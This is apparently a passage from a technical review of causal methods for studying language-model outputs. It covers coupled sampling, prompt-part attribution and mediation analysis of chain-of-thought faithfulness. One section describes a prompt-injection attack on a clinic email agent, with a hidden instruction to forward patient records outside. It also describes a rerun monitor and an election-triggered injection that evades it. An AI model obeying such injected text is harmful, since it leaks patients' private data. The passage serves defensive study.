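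Stability isn't always desirable either. Chatzi and colleagues cite Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal, who argue that it must be justified by the subject matter and that it sometimes permits counterfactuals it is meant to exclude. When Chatzi and colleagues tried inverse transform sampling, reusing the noise still kept the new text closer to the original than fresh noise did, though less so than with the Gumbel-max trick.

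### Rewriting a student's work

Some applications need a useful counterfactual more than a true one. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos et al., 2026) describes a program for showing students an improved version of their own writing, since a model essay by someone else may be too different to learn from. The program treats the student's text as if a language model had written it, infers the noise that would have produced it, and reuses that noise with a prompt that asks for a different score. It multiplies the noise by a factor β, and a larger β keeps the result closer to the student's text.

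On summaries by school pupils, they compared their system with telling the same Llama model to make minimal edits. Similarity to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.39 for their system and 0.31 for the instruction. Agreement between the requested score and an automated grader's score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.67 for their system and 0.18 for the instruction. Replaying the noise contributed little to the higher agreement. Their system also included extra training on graded student work, and with that training but without replaying the noise, agreement was 0.69 and similarity was 0.32. On longer essays by university students, replaying the noise raised similarity from 0.22 to 0.48 but lowered agreement from 0.61 to 0.40.

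Four experienced teachers each compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries. When they saw a difference in similarity, they judged the replayed version closer to the pupil's own summary in 62% of cases. They did not find it significantly more useful overall.

McNichols and colleagues say that these texts are counterfactuals only under a model that stands in for the student, because real students plan, revise and go back to earlier sentences. Scaling the noise also departs from a strict counterfactual, which would keep the noise the same. Both points would matter to anyone who claimed to know what the student would have written, but they matter little to a teacher who wants a good example.

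### When the same token means something else

Replaying the noise favors the token the model originally chose, which can be a mistake if the edit changes what that token means. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an adventure game with numbered options. A model meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. An experimenter asks what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. Noise that favored "2" in the woods also favors "2" in the jungle, so the method treats a cautious choice as evidence that the model would have made a reckless one. The clinic would have the same problem if its edit reordered lettered options.

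Their remedy is to carry over the meaning of the choice instead of the token. The experimenter first sorts the original action into a category, such as "cautious", and infers noise for the category, then works out which category the model would have chosen in the new situation. Finally, the method picks among the new actions according to how well they fit that category and how likely the model was to choose them anyway. Suppose the model would face the lion with probability 0.5 and take two cautious options with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. If the probability that the model would have chosen the "cautious" category is 0.9, the probabilities of the two cautious options rise to 0.54 and 0.36, and the probability of facing the lion falls to 0.10. The method needs many samples from the model but not its probabilities, so it also works when a service hides them.

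Pona and colleagues tested this on 250 short biographies, using a change inside GPT2-XL that made its text more typical of biographies of women. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases when they replayed token noise and in 4% when they carried over the profession as the category. In a second test, they replaced the last token of prompts taken from Reddit comments. The emotion in the continuation changed in 32% of cases with token noise and in 2% with their method.

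These figures show that the method works as intended, but not that its counterfactuals are more accurate, because a method that carries over the profession will change it less often. The improvement was smaller when another language model chose the categories, with rates of change of 54% and 27% for the Reddit prompts. The result also depends on the assumption that the categories are well chosen. This is easiest to defend when the category is the outcome people care about, such as whether the advice is to see a doctor.

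### Fewer samples, and sometimes a different winner

Coupled sampling is also useful to people who have no interest in single answers, because it makes averages more precise. Let R and R′ be the scores of two answers. Then

Var(R − R′) with separate noise = Var(R − R′) with shared noise + 2 Cov(R, R′),

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the same noise tends to make both answers good or both bad. For the clinic's two prompts, the variance per pair of answers falls from 0.49 to 0.11. With 100 answers to each prompt, the 95% interval for the effect shrinks from ±0.14 to about ±0.06. It now runs from 0.06 to 0.18 and excludes zero. With separate noise, an interval this narrow would take between four and five times as many answers.

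This example is a best case, and it doesn't require sampling. As Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out, someone who can control the sampler for a one-token answer can usually just read the probabilities. The reduction in samples is more useful for longer answers, but also harder to predict. They tested it by giving different models the same noise and the same questions. They needed 40% fewer samples to reach a given accuracy when comparing Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on college computer science questions. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and was close to zero for very different ones. It should usually be near the high end for two versions of a prompt that differ by a few words, since the model is the same and its probabilities are often similar.

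Sharing the noise doesn't change the average difference in score, but it can change how often one answer beats the other. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two questions:

| Model | Chance of the better answer, question 1 | Chance of the better answer, question 2 | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
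| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model 3 has the highest win rate and model 1 the lowest with separate noise, but model 1 comes first with shared noise. Many of the wins with separate noise are luck, because a model can win a round in which it was no more likely than its rival to give the better answer. In this example, the ranking with shared noise matches the ranking by average quality, where model 1 leads with 0.70.

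The same thing happened on a smaller scale with real models. GPT-4o judged answers to 500 questions from six models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it. Each model's win rate was averaged over the other five. With separate noise, the full and compressed Llama models had win rates of 0.386 and 0.383, too close to tell apart. With shared noise, the rates were 0.367 and 0.356, and the full model was clearly ahead. A developer who chooses between two prompts by asking a judge which answer is better should therefore say whether the answers shared their noise, or compare average scores, which don't depend on whether the noise is shared.

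### Chance is gone but wording remains

Shared noise removes random variation from a comparison, but not the effects of incidental wording. Chatzi and colleagues made other small changes to the story about Captain Lyra and replayed the original noise each time. When they deleted "trusty" from a description of her ship, she ended up "lost at sea" instead of "haunted by the what-ifs". When they renamed the ship, a rival captain appeared and defeated her. Since renaming the ship also changed the plot, Maeve's happy ending isn't enough to conclude that the model prefers the name Maeve.

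De Mijolla and colleagues treat chance and wording as separate problems. To reduce the effect of wording, they have another model rephrase the question several ways. They then run all the versions at once and choose each token from the geometric mean of the versions' distributions. They tested this on 300 questions and a rewording of each. Shared noise alone made the two answers more similar at every temperature above zero, and adding the combined distribution brought the total improvement to more than 10% for some models. Combining the distributions takes more computation. It also changes the model's probabilities, so the result applies to a modified system rather than the one patients use.

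An auditor can combine coupled sampling with the paraphrase baseline without changing the model. For each of many patients, the clinic would generate answers to the original prompt, the edited prompt and a matched paraphrase, using the same noise for all three. If removing the occupation changes the advice no more often than the paraphrase does, a changed answer for one patient is poor evidence that the occupation mattered, even though the edit caused the change.

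## Dividing the effect among the parts of a prompt

In the tests so far, the clinic's staff knew which sentence they wanted to edit. A working triage prompt might contain twenty sentences of instructions, examples and patient notes, and the staff may not know which of them led to the advice. The obvious method, removing one sentence at a time and rerunning the model, can give a score of zero to sentences that matter a great deal.

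### When two sentences say the same thing

Suppose a patient writes "I can't catch my breath" near the start of a message and "I'm struggling to breathe" near the end. With neither sentence, the model answers "see a doctor" with probability 0.1. With either one the probability is 0.9, and with both it is still 0.9. Let v(S) be the probability when the prompt contains the set S of these sentences. The removal score of sentence A, also called its leave-one-out score, is

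v({A, B}) − v({B}) = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

Sentence B also scores 0. Someone who deleted both sentences on the strength of these scores would lower the probability by 0.8.

Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings among its members, handle this case differently. Imagine adding the sentences in a random order and recording how much each one raises the probability when it arrives. The earlier sentence raises it by 0.8 and the later one adds nothing. Each sentence comes first half the time, so each receives 0.4. For n parts, the Shapley value of part i is the average, over all possible orders, of

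v(parts before i, plus i) − v(parts before i).

The Shapley values always add up to the total effect, which is 0.8 here, but no single edit changes the probability by 0.4. The opposite situation can also produce the same values. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 only when "I hit my head" and "I take blood thinners" are both present, each sentence again has a Shapley value of 0.4.

| Measure | Either sentence is enough | Both are needed | Question it answers |
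|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one sentence | 0 | 0.8 | What if only this sentence had been missing? |
| Add one sentence to neither | 0.8 | 0 | Is this sentence enough by itself? |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 | What is this sentence's share of the total? |
| Remove both sentences | 0.8 for the pair | 0.8 for the pair | Do the sentences matter together? |

An editor who wants to shorten the prompt needs removal scores, recalculated after every deletion. Shapley values suit someone who has to divide a fixed total, such as a payment to the publishers of several retrieved documents.

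Shapley values also take a lot of computation. For twenty sentences, removal scores require 21 versions of the prompt, while exact Shapley values require all 1,048,576 combinations of sentences. In practice, researchers estimate them from a sample of the orders in which the sentences could be added. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) adapt SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, to long prompts and generated text.

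### Fitting a simple model to random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead delete many sentences at once. Their program takes a response that the model has already written. It keeps each sentence of the supporting text with probability one half, then computes the probability p that the model would write the same response from what remains. After repeating this with different random deletions, it fits a linear formula:

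ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁r₁ + … + w_d r_d.

Here rᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed in and 0 if it didn't, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The formula is called a surrogate because it stands in for the language model. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this allows fewer deletions than there are sentences, because a response often depends on only a few sentences. In one example, the program needed 32 random deletions to find the two sentences, out of 98, mainly responsible for an answer about the weather in Antarctica.

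Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets for question answering and summarization. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the original response became. Using 32 deletions per response to compute its scores, ContextCite matched or beat one-at-a-time removal and scores based on attention weights, gradients or text similarity. One-at-a-time removal finds the best single sentence to delete by definition, so in the one-sentence test ContextCite's only possible advantage over it is needing less computation.

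A high score means that a sentence influenced the response, but not necessarily that it supports what the response says. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement as a result, ContextCite should still give that sentence a high score, whereas an ordinary citation method might cite nothing. The score also depends on the exact wording of the response, so a deletion will lower p even if it only makes the model give the same advice in other words.

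The linear formula assumes that the effects of sentences add up on the log-odds scale, which is not true of the two breathing sentences. Fitted to all four combinations without the LASSO penalty, the formula gives each sentence a weight of 2.2. It predicts that deleting one of them lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.75, but the true probability is 0.9 before and after the deletion. If the formula predicted probabilities directly, each weight would be 0.4, the same as the Shapley value. The two measures can differ when there are more than two sentences. With three interchangeable sentences, each has a Shapley value of 0.27 but a weight of 0.20 in the formula that predicts probabilities.

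Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, point out that surrogates come with no guarantee of accuracy and can fail when parts of the prompt interact. Their own method estimates the removal score of every token at once. It fades tokens out of the model's attention calculation by degrees, and uses derivatives along random combinations of tokens to work out what full removal would do. If the output responds smoothly enough to this fading, the number of evaluations needed for an error of about ε is proportional to

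√(ln(1/ε)) / ε,

however long the prompt is. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many evaluations. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. The experimenter needs access to the model's internals, however, and each evaluation costs more than an ordinary run. Even perfectly accurate removal scores would still be zero for the breathing sentences.

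### Searching for a combination

Redundancy is less of a problem for a method that scores a group of words as a whole. *JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking for a story about "the doctor and his patient". Deleting either "doctor" or "patient" changes the story little because each word implies the other. Removing one word at a time may therefore rank "his" above both.

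JoPA looks for the k tokens whose joint removal makes the original response y least likely. Formally, it tries to maximize

p(y | full prompt) − p(y | prompt with the k tokens masked).

Testing every group of three tokens in a 100-token prompt would take 161,700 runs, so JoPA tests only some of them. It first computes the gradient, which estimates how sensitive the response's probability is to each token, and masks the k tokens with the largest values. It then repeatedly picks one masked token and one unmasked token at random, favoring tokens with large gradients, and swaps them. JoPA keeps the swap if it makes the response less likely and undoes it otherwise.

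Chang and colleagues tested JoPA on about 110 prompts from each of three datasets, masking three tokens per prompt. They compared it with random masking and with Captum, a software library whose method scores tokens one at a time. On news prompts, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was on average 0.60 times as likely to write its original response after JoPA's masking, 0.91 times after Captum's and 0.94 times after random masking. On counseling conversations, the figures were 0.71, 0.76 and 0.96, in the same order. JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, and Captum took 20 to 30 minutes.

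These ratios favor JoPA because they measure what it searches for. A fairer test is how much the model's new response differs in meaning from the original. On the news prompts, the similarity between the two responses was 0.84 with JoPA and 0.90 with Captum for Llama 2, but 0.772 and 0.775 for Vicuna. The advantage of searching for combinations seems to vary considerably between models.

JoPA can also miss a redundant pair. Suppose it starts by masking two irrelevant sentences instead of the two about breathing. Swapping in one breathing sentence leaves the probability at 0.9, so JoPA rejects the swap and never reaches the pair. In practice, a swap usually changes the probability at least slightly, which gives the search some guidance, but the result still depends on the starting point.

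### Finding what to remove to get rid of a trait

Sometimes the exact response matters less than a trait it has, such as an alarming tone. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) look for the smallest sets of prompt parts that, when masked, bring the trait below a chosen threshold. A set counts as smallest if masking only some of its parts would not be enough.

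The experimenter supplies a classifier that detects the trait and a rule for combining its results over repeated answers into a score, such as the share of answers that are toxic. If the original prompt's score exceeds a threshold, the algorithm replaces each word or sentence in turn with underscores and generates a new set of answers. Any single part whose replacement brings the score below the threshold is an explanation. The algorithm then tries combinations of the remaining parts, starting with the smallest and most promising, until it has five explanations or 60 seconds have passed. With a threshold of 0.5, it would reject each breathing sentence on its own and then identify the two together as an explanation.

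Goethals and colleagues tried this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. In one case study, the models continued news headlines and a classifier labeled the political leaning of the continuations. A headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate led to right-leaning text in 8 of 10 runs with each model. Masking "RFK" reduced this to 3 of 10 for Llama. For OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced it to 0 of 10, and masking the word "to" reduced it almost as much, to 1 of 10.

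With ten runs per version, chance alone can easily produce false explanations. Suppose a headline leads to right-leaning text 60% of the time and none of its ten words makes any difference. For each word, there is still a 17% chance that fewer than five of the ten runs lean right when that word is masked. Across all ten words, the algorithm has an 84% chance of reporting at least one false explanation.

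Goethals and colleagues got better evidence from a follow-up test. They collected the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in headlines, then picked 100 new headlines that contained many of them. OLMo's continuations of these headlines leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms lowered the rate to 31.4%. The words, or the topics they indicate, seem to affect the output.

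The results for other traits were weaker. In a study of toxicity, new prompts built from words in the explanations led to toxic output 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from any words in the original offending prompts. With 100 samples of each, chance could easily produce that gap. In a study of negative sentiment in stories, paraphrasing the sentences that the algorithm had identified lowered the average score from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the improvement did not depend on which sentences were paraphrased.

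### What to put in the gap

When "to" was masked, OLMo's result fell from 8 in 10 to 1 in 10, which is probably too large a drop to be sampling noise. Masking any of five different words had almost the same effect, so the underscores may have been responsible. A headline with a blank in it looks like a fill-in exercise, so the model may have stopped writing news. Goethals and colleagues got comparable results with special masking tokens, but those are also filler and could have the same effect.

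Deleting a word outright can also leave an ungrammatical sentence, and deleting a sentence can leave a later "it" with nothing to refer to. If "My son has asthma" is deleted and "It got worse last night" remains, the model may guess at a different illness, and the removal score then includes the effect of that confusion. Deleting half the sentences at random, as ContextCite does, makes such prompts common.

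An experimenter can reduce these problems by removing self-contained units and repeating the test with a different replacement, such as a neutral sentence of similar length. Substituting a matched paraphrase shows how much any change at that place in the prompt would affect the output. If a part's score depends heavily on what replaces it, the experimenter should report the replacement with the score.

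### Instructions, code and examples

It is easier to make clean removals when a prompt has clearly separate components. Gupta, Bhatt and Jana (2025), in *CodeSCM*, studied programming tasks whose prompts combine instructions in English, code such as a function header, meaningful function names, and examples of inputs with their correct outputs. They removed one component at a time, or replaced the function name with a standard one, and measured how many of the resulting programs passed a set of tests. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo on two sets of Python problems:

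| Change to the prompt | HumanEval+ (164 problems) | mMBPP+ (399 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% correct | 73% correct |
| Remove the instructions | −42 points | −19 points |
| Remove the code | −2 points | −1 point |
| Standardize the function name | −19 points | −43 points |
| Remove the input-output examples | −5 points | −12 points |

These are removal scores, so they don't divide the total accuracy into shares. The components also overlap. A function called "sort_by_length" needs little further instruction, which may be why GPT-4 Turbo still solved about 40% of the HumanEval+ problems with no instructions. The model may also have remembered solutions. After the researchers standardized the function names, it still produced the original name in 11.5% of these problems, so it had probably seen them in training. The instructions would likely matter more for new problems.

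The effect of a component also depends on how the researcher scores the output. On 55 Java problems, removing the code from the prompt lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 44% to zero. Gupta and colleagues found that without this code, models made up the part of the program where the tests were supposed to start. The code specified where the solution had to go, and a correct method in the wrong place would still have failed.

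### Learning from a large pool of prompts

A company that has already tried hundreds of prompts may want to learn from those results instead of running new removals. But a simple comparison can mislead, as with the exclamation marks in the triage logs. Suppose adding a worked example always raises a model's score by 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.9 on easy questions and from 0.3 to 0.4 on hard ones. If there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and 80% of the easy ones but only 20% of the hard ones came with an example, the average score is 0.80 with an example and 0.40 without, so the apparent effect is 0.40, four times the true one.

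Double machine learning, the method Chen and colleagues use, corrects for this with two predictions. One model predicts the score Y from the question x alone, and another predicts the prompt's features z from the question. The method then subtracts both predictions and estimates how the remainders are related:

Y − E[Y | x] = θ(x) · (z − E[z | x]) + noise.

In the example, the expected score on an easy question is 0.88, and the expected value of z, which is 1 when there is a worked example, is 0.8. An easy question with a worked example exceeds the expected score by 0.02 and the expected z by 0.2. Dividing 0.02 by 0.2 gives the true effect of 0.1. To avoid overfitting, the program makes each prediction with models trained on other parts of the data.

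Without random assignment of prompts, the estimate depends on three assumptions. First, the representation of the question, x, must capture everything that influenced both the choice of prompt and the score. If expert users write better prompts and also ask clearer questions, for example, x must reflect that clarity. Second, each kind of question must have appeared with a range of prompts, because the data can't show how a prompt works on questions nobody used it for. Third, Chen and colleagues assume that for a given question, the score changes linearly with the prompt's features.

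Their experiments ran every prompt on every question, so they don't test the correction for confounding. For mathematics, that meant 185 questions, 201 prompts and 37,185 answers. On new questions and prompts, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.06 for mathematics, 0.13 for drawing charts and 0.15 for data analysis. An ordinary predictive model scored lower, at 0.04, 0.10 and 0.13, but all these correlations are low. With prompts chosen with the method's help, the language model solved 90.0% of 300 test problems in mathematics, against 89.3% for the best competing method, a difference of two problems.

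The method also doesn't identify which sentence in a prompt had an effect, because its features are combinations of the numbers in the prompt's embedding. Chen and colleagues checked whether these features matched recognizable aspects of a prompt, such as how strict its constraints were, and the correlations they highlighted were below 0.2. The method may help a company choose among whole prompts, but someone who wants to know whether a certain example helped would do better to remove it and measure the difference.

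### Rerunning an agent without the user's request

An agent is a model that can take actions through software, such as sending email. Its prompt mixes the user's request with text from web pages, files and messages, where an attacker can hide instructions. A removal test can help detect this attack, known as prompt injection. Before the agent carries out an action, a monitoring program reruns the step without the user's request and checks whether the agent proposes the same action.

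Suppose a nurse asks the clinic's agent to summarize the morning's email, one message contains a hidden instruction to forward all patient records to an outside address, and the agent proposes to forward them. If the agent still proposes this after the nurse's request is removed from the prompt, something else in the prompt is causing the action, and the program should block it until a person reviews it. If the agent no longer proposes it, the request was probably necessary for the action.

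The test has the same weaknesses as removal scores. If an earlier message or the agent's own notes repeat the request, the agent may still propose a legitimate action after the request is removed, which would trigger a false alarm. The agent might also open the inbox whatever the nurse asks, so the program should focus on actions that could do harm. The test would also miss some attacks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe an injected instruction that takes effect only if the user asks about an election. Without the user's question, the agent would have no reason to follow the instruction, and the test would wrongly treat the action as something the user wanted. An agent with no request at all may behave unpredictably, so the program should replace the removed request with a neutral one and rerun the step several times.

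Attribution can reveal some of the attacks that the rerun test misses, because it scores the injected text itself. In experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influence through long agent conversations, reports that each use of ContextCite takes 64 passes over the conversation, while methods based on attention weights take one. A monitoring program could run the rerun test, which takes less compute, on every risky action and use attribution only on the actions it flags, but the program would still miss any attack that the rerun test passed.

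## Tracing how the effect reaches the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the clinic's triage model does this, and a patient adds the hint "My neighbor thinks I should see a doctor" to the message. Over many runs, the share of "see a doctor" answers rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The hint may have changed the reasoning, which then led to a different answer. Or the model may have written the same kind of reasoning as before and changed its answer anyway. A nurse who corrects the model's reasoning can stop only the influence that passes through it.

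### Direct and indirect effects

The reasoning is a mediator here, since it lies between the prompt and the answer. Call the prompt without the hint x₀ and the prompt with it x₁. Let R(x) be the reasoning that the model writes for prompt x. Let Y(x, r) be 1 if the model answers "see a doctor" after prompt x and reasoning r, and 0 otherwise. The total effect of the hint is

TE = E[Y(x₁, R(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, R(x₀))] = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30.

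To split this effect, the staff take reasoning that the model wrote without the hint, paste it after the prompt with the hint, and let the model write only the final answer. Suppose half of these answers are "see a doctor". The direct effect is the change that the hint causes while the reasoning stays as it was:

DE = E[Y(x₁, R(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀, R(x₀))] = 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10.

The indirect effect is the further change when the model uses the reasoning it wrote with the hint:

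IE = E[Y(x₁, R(x₁))] − E[Y(x₁, R(x₀))] = 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20.

So a third of the effect bypasses the written reasoning and the rest passes through it. A direct effect of 0.10 takes many runs to measure. With 800 answers per version, each based on newly written reasoning, the 95% interval is about ±0.05.

A randomized medical trial can't measure this split directly, because a doctor can't give a patient a drug while keeping the patient's blood pressure at what it would have been without the drug. With a language model, the clinic's staff can create the equivalent combination just by copying some text.

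The size of the indirect effect depends on which prompt the experimenter holds fixed. The staff could instead take the reasoning the model wrote with the hint and paste it after the prompt without the hint. Suppose 48% of the resulting answers are "see a doctor". The indirect effect is then only 0.08, and adding the direct effect gives 0.18 of the total 0.30. The remaining 0.12 appears only when the hint and the reasoning it produced are both present. For example, the reasoning might say that other people have noticed the symptoms, which has little effect on the answer when the prompt mentions no neighbor.

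The model reads the hint before the pasted reasoning, so the hint can change how the model interprets that reasoning, even though its wording stays the same. The direct effect includes any such change.

### Editing the instruction and the reasoning separately

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, ran an early test of this kind on four models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using six sets of problems in arithmetic, mathematics and logic. To test whether the reasoning affected the answer, they kept the instruction fixed and replaced the model's chain of thought with a correct solution or a corrupted one. They corrupted solutions by changing the numbers at random or negating the last third of the statements. To test whether the instruction affected the answer, they kept the reasoning fixed and either reworded the instruction or added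 a misleading hint, such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer.

They judged each effect by McNemar's test, which compares the same problems before and after an edit. If b answers go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

If 20 answers change from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, the statistic is 9 and the p-value is 0.003. If 50 change each way, the statistic is zero, so the test doesn't detect effects that cancel out. It also doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

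The results sort each combination of model and task into one of four causal structures:

| Structure | Changing the reasoning affects accuracy | Changing the instruction affects accuracy | GPT-3.5's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | GSM8K (math word problems), FOLIO (logic) |
| Common cause | No | Yes | Addition |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | Multiplication, ProofWriter and LogiQA (logic) |
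| Isolation | No | No | None |

Bao and colleagues regard the causal chain as the ideal because the answer follows from the reasoning. Under a common cause, the reasoning is more like an explanation of an answer the model reached another way.

GPT-3.5's results for addition and word problems were very different. On addition problems, a misleading hint cut accuracy from 0.782 to 0.228 even though the reasoning stayed the same. Part of this effect may have come from the change in wording, since rewording the instruction alone cut accuracy to 0.532. Supplying correct reasoning did not help, and corrupting it did no significant harm. On GSM8K word problems, corrupted reasoning cut accuracy from 0.742 to 0.018, while accuracy was 0.742 with a reworded instruction and 0.746 with a misleading hint.

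Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and task were causal chains. Ten were full connections, and the other two structures had five each. Larger models were not consistently closer to the ideal.

### What the four labels hide

An effect that is not statistically significant may still be real. When GPT-3.5 used its own reasoning, a misleading hint lowered its accuracy on multiplication by 0.042, which was not significant, but a smaller drop of 0.017 on ProofWriter was. McNemar's test can produce this result if nearly all the answers that changed on ProofWriter went from right to wrong, while those on multiplication changed in both directions.

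The labels also depend on the number of problems. FOLIO had only 204, and the hint lowered accuracy by 0.025, or about five problems. Even if those five were the only answers that changed, the result would have missed the threshold of p < 0.01. The label "causal chain" for FOLIO may therefore reflect a small sample. Bao and colleagues say that their categories depend on statistical significance and that every model mixes the behaviors to some extent.

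The instruction test also left the question unchanged, so the lack of effect from rewording and hints on GSM8K doesn't show that the question influences the answer only through the reasoning.

Another problem is that inserted reasoning is unlike the reasoning a model would have written. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, on adding three-digit numbers step by step. The researchers changed a digit in one step, for example turning "511 + 30" into "611 + 30", and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. The model followed the edit 39% of the time on average over five steps, and about half the time even at the last step, where it only had to copy the total.

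A model that reaches the right answer after corrupted reasoning may have noticed the mistake rather than largely ignored its written steps. When the researchers let the model continue freely after an error and read 60 of the results, it had openly corrected the error in 73% of them, carried it through to a wrong total in 3%, and reached the right total without openly correcting it in the rest. A right answer is therefore weak evidence about whether the model would have used the same step if it had been correct.

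### Do reasoning models follow their reasoning more closely?

*Correlation or Causation* repeated the test in 2025 with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long passage of exploratory thinking, then a shorter set of steps, then the answer. Corrupting the steps significantly lowered its accuracy on all six tasks, by 8% to 72% of the largest possible amount. A misleading hint had a significant effect only on addition, where accuracy fell from 0.996 to 0.978. Five of the six tasks therefore counted as causal chains for DeepSeek-R1, compared with two for GPT-4.

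The paper attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Models trained only to imitate a reasoning model's output showed no such improvement. But GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 differ in many other ways, so comparing them provides only weak evidence about training. The labels are also somewhat unstable. The 2024 paper labeled GPT-4 on GSM8K a causal chain, while the 2025 paper labeled it isolation. The label for ProofWriter changed from full connection to causal chain.

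Corrupting DeepSeek-R1's long thinking passage had no significant effect on any task. The short steps were still intact, so the model could get the answer from them. The thinking may have strongly influenced those steps when the model wrote them, but an experiment that holds the steps fixed can't detect that influence.

### Changing the question itself

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied mediation analysis to 12 models. Instead of adding a hint, they changed the question. One question was whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and its altered version asked about Neptune. They then combined each question with the reasoning for the other. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer, with the first subscript showing the question and the second the reasoning, and 0 marking the original. Their effects are

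DE = E[Y₀₀ − Y₁₀],

IE = E[Y₀₀ − Y₀₁].

Their indirect effect keeps the original question, whereas the figure of 0.20 in the clinic's example keeps the prompt with the hint. These are the results for two models, in percentage points:

| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
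| GSM8K | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

On GSM8K, ChatGPT's answers depended almost entirely on the reasoning, while GPT-4's depended more on the question. GPT-4 was better at math and may have been able to solve many problems regardless of the reasoning. On StrategyQA, both effects were larger for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT, but GPT-4's accuracy also had further to fall, since it started at 93.5%, compared with 69.2% for ChatGPT.

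A large direct effect can be reasonable in this experiment. Reasoning about Vulcan doesn't help answer a question about Neptune, so a model is right to disregard it. By contrast, a neighbor's opinion should have little influence on the advice, either directly or indirectly.

### Intermediate steps that determine the answer

With free-form reasoning, it is often unclear how editing a step should change the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each rubric item true or false and adding up the points, so if someone flips an item, the new score is known exactly. The other tasks use a checklist for verifying claims, a database query about a table, and a record of a program's variables as it runs.

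They tested 12 models and calculated how often the final answer matched the model's own intermediate steps, then how often it matched both those steps and, in a second run, an edited version of them. The second figure averaged around 20 percentage points lower in three of the four tasks. Part of this gap arises because passing two checks is harder than passing one. A model that applied the rule correctly 85% of the time, independently in each run, would pass both checks 72% of the time and show a gap of 13 points even if it never ignored the intermediate steps.

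Some gaps were too large for this explanation to account for. The largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, gave an output that matched its own record of a program's variables in 74% of cases. After the record was edited, its output matched the edited version in only 17%. The model probably worked out the result from the program instead. On the chemistry task, where the score depends on the rubric's weights, the same model's output matched its record in 83% of cases both before and after the edit.

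Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. A nurse who corrects a triage checklist may therefore find that the model's advice doesn't change. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the researchers could correct only the cases the model had got wrong, and these were probably harder.

The most effective remedy, having the model pass its checklist to a program that applies the rule, removed most of the problem. Training models to follow edited steps also helped substantially, but stronger instructions helped only a little. If the clinic has a fixed rule for turning a checklist into advice, ordinary software should apply that rule.

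### Blocking the direct route

Most reasoning has no such rule, so *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tried to block the direct route from the question to the answer inside the model. A language model uses an operation called attention to draw information from earlier tokens as it computes each new one. *CASE* lets the model write its reasoning normally, then sets the answer's attention to the question to zero while still letting the answer draw on the reasoning.

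CASE also trains the model to answer from the reasoning alone. Some training examples pair a question with reasoning that leads to a different answer, and the model learns to give that answer. Others leave the reasoning unchanged but add a misleading hint to the question or remove the question, and the model learns to keep its answer.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on four sets of questions and measured the direct effect using a metric from Paul and colleagues, where 0 means no effect. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on easy science questions, blocking attention and adding the extra training lowered the effect from 0.358 to 0.002, while accuracy rose from 92.2% to 94.4%. Most of this drop came from blocking attention, which lowered the effect to 0.018 without the extra training, whereas the training alone lowered it only to 0.230.

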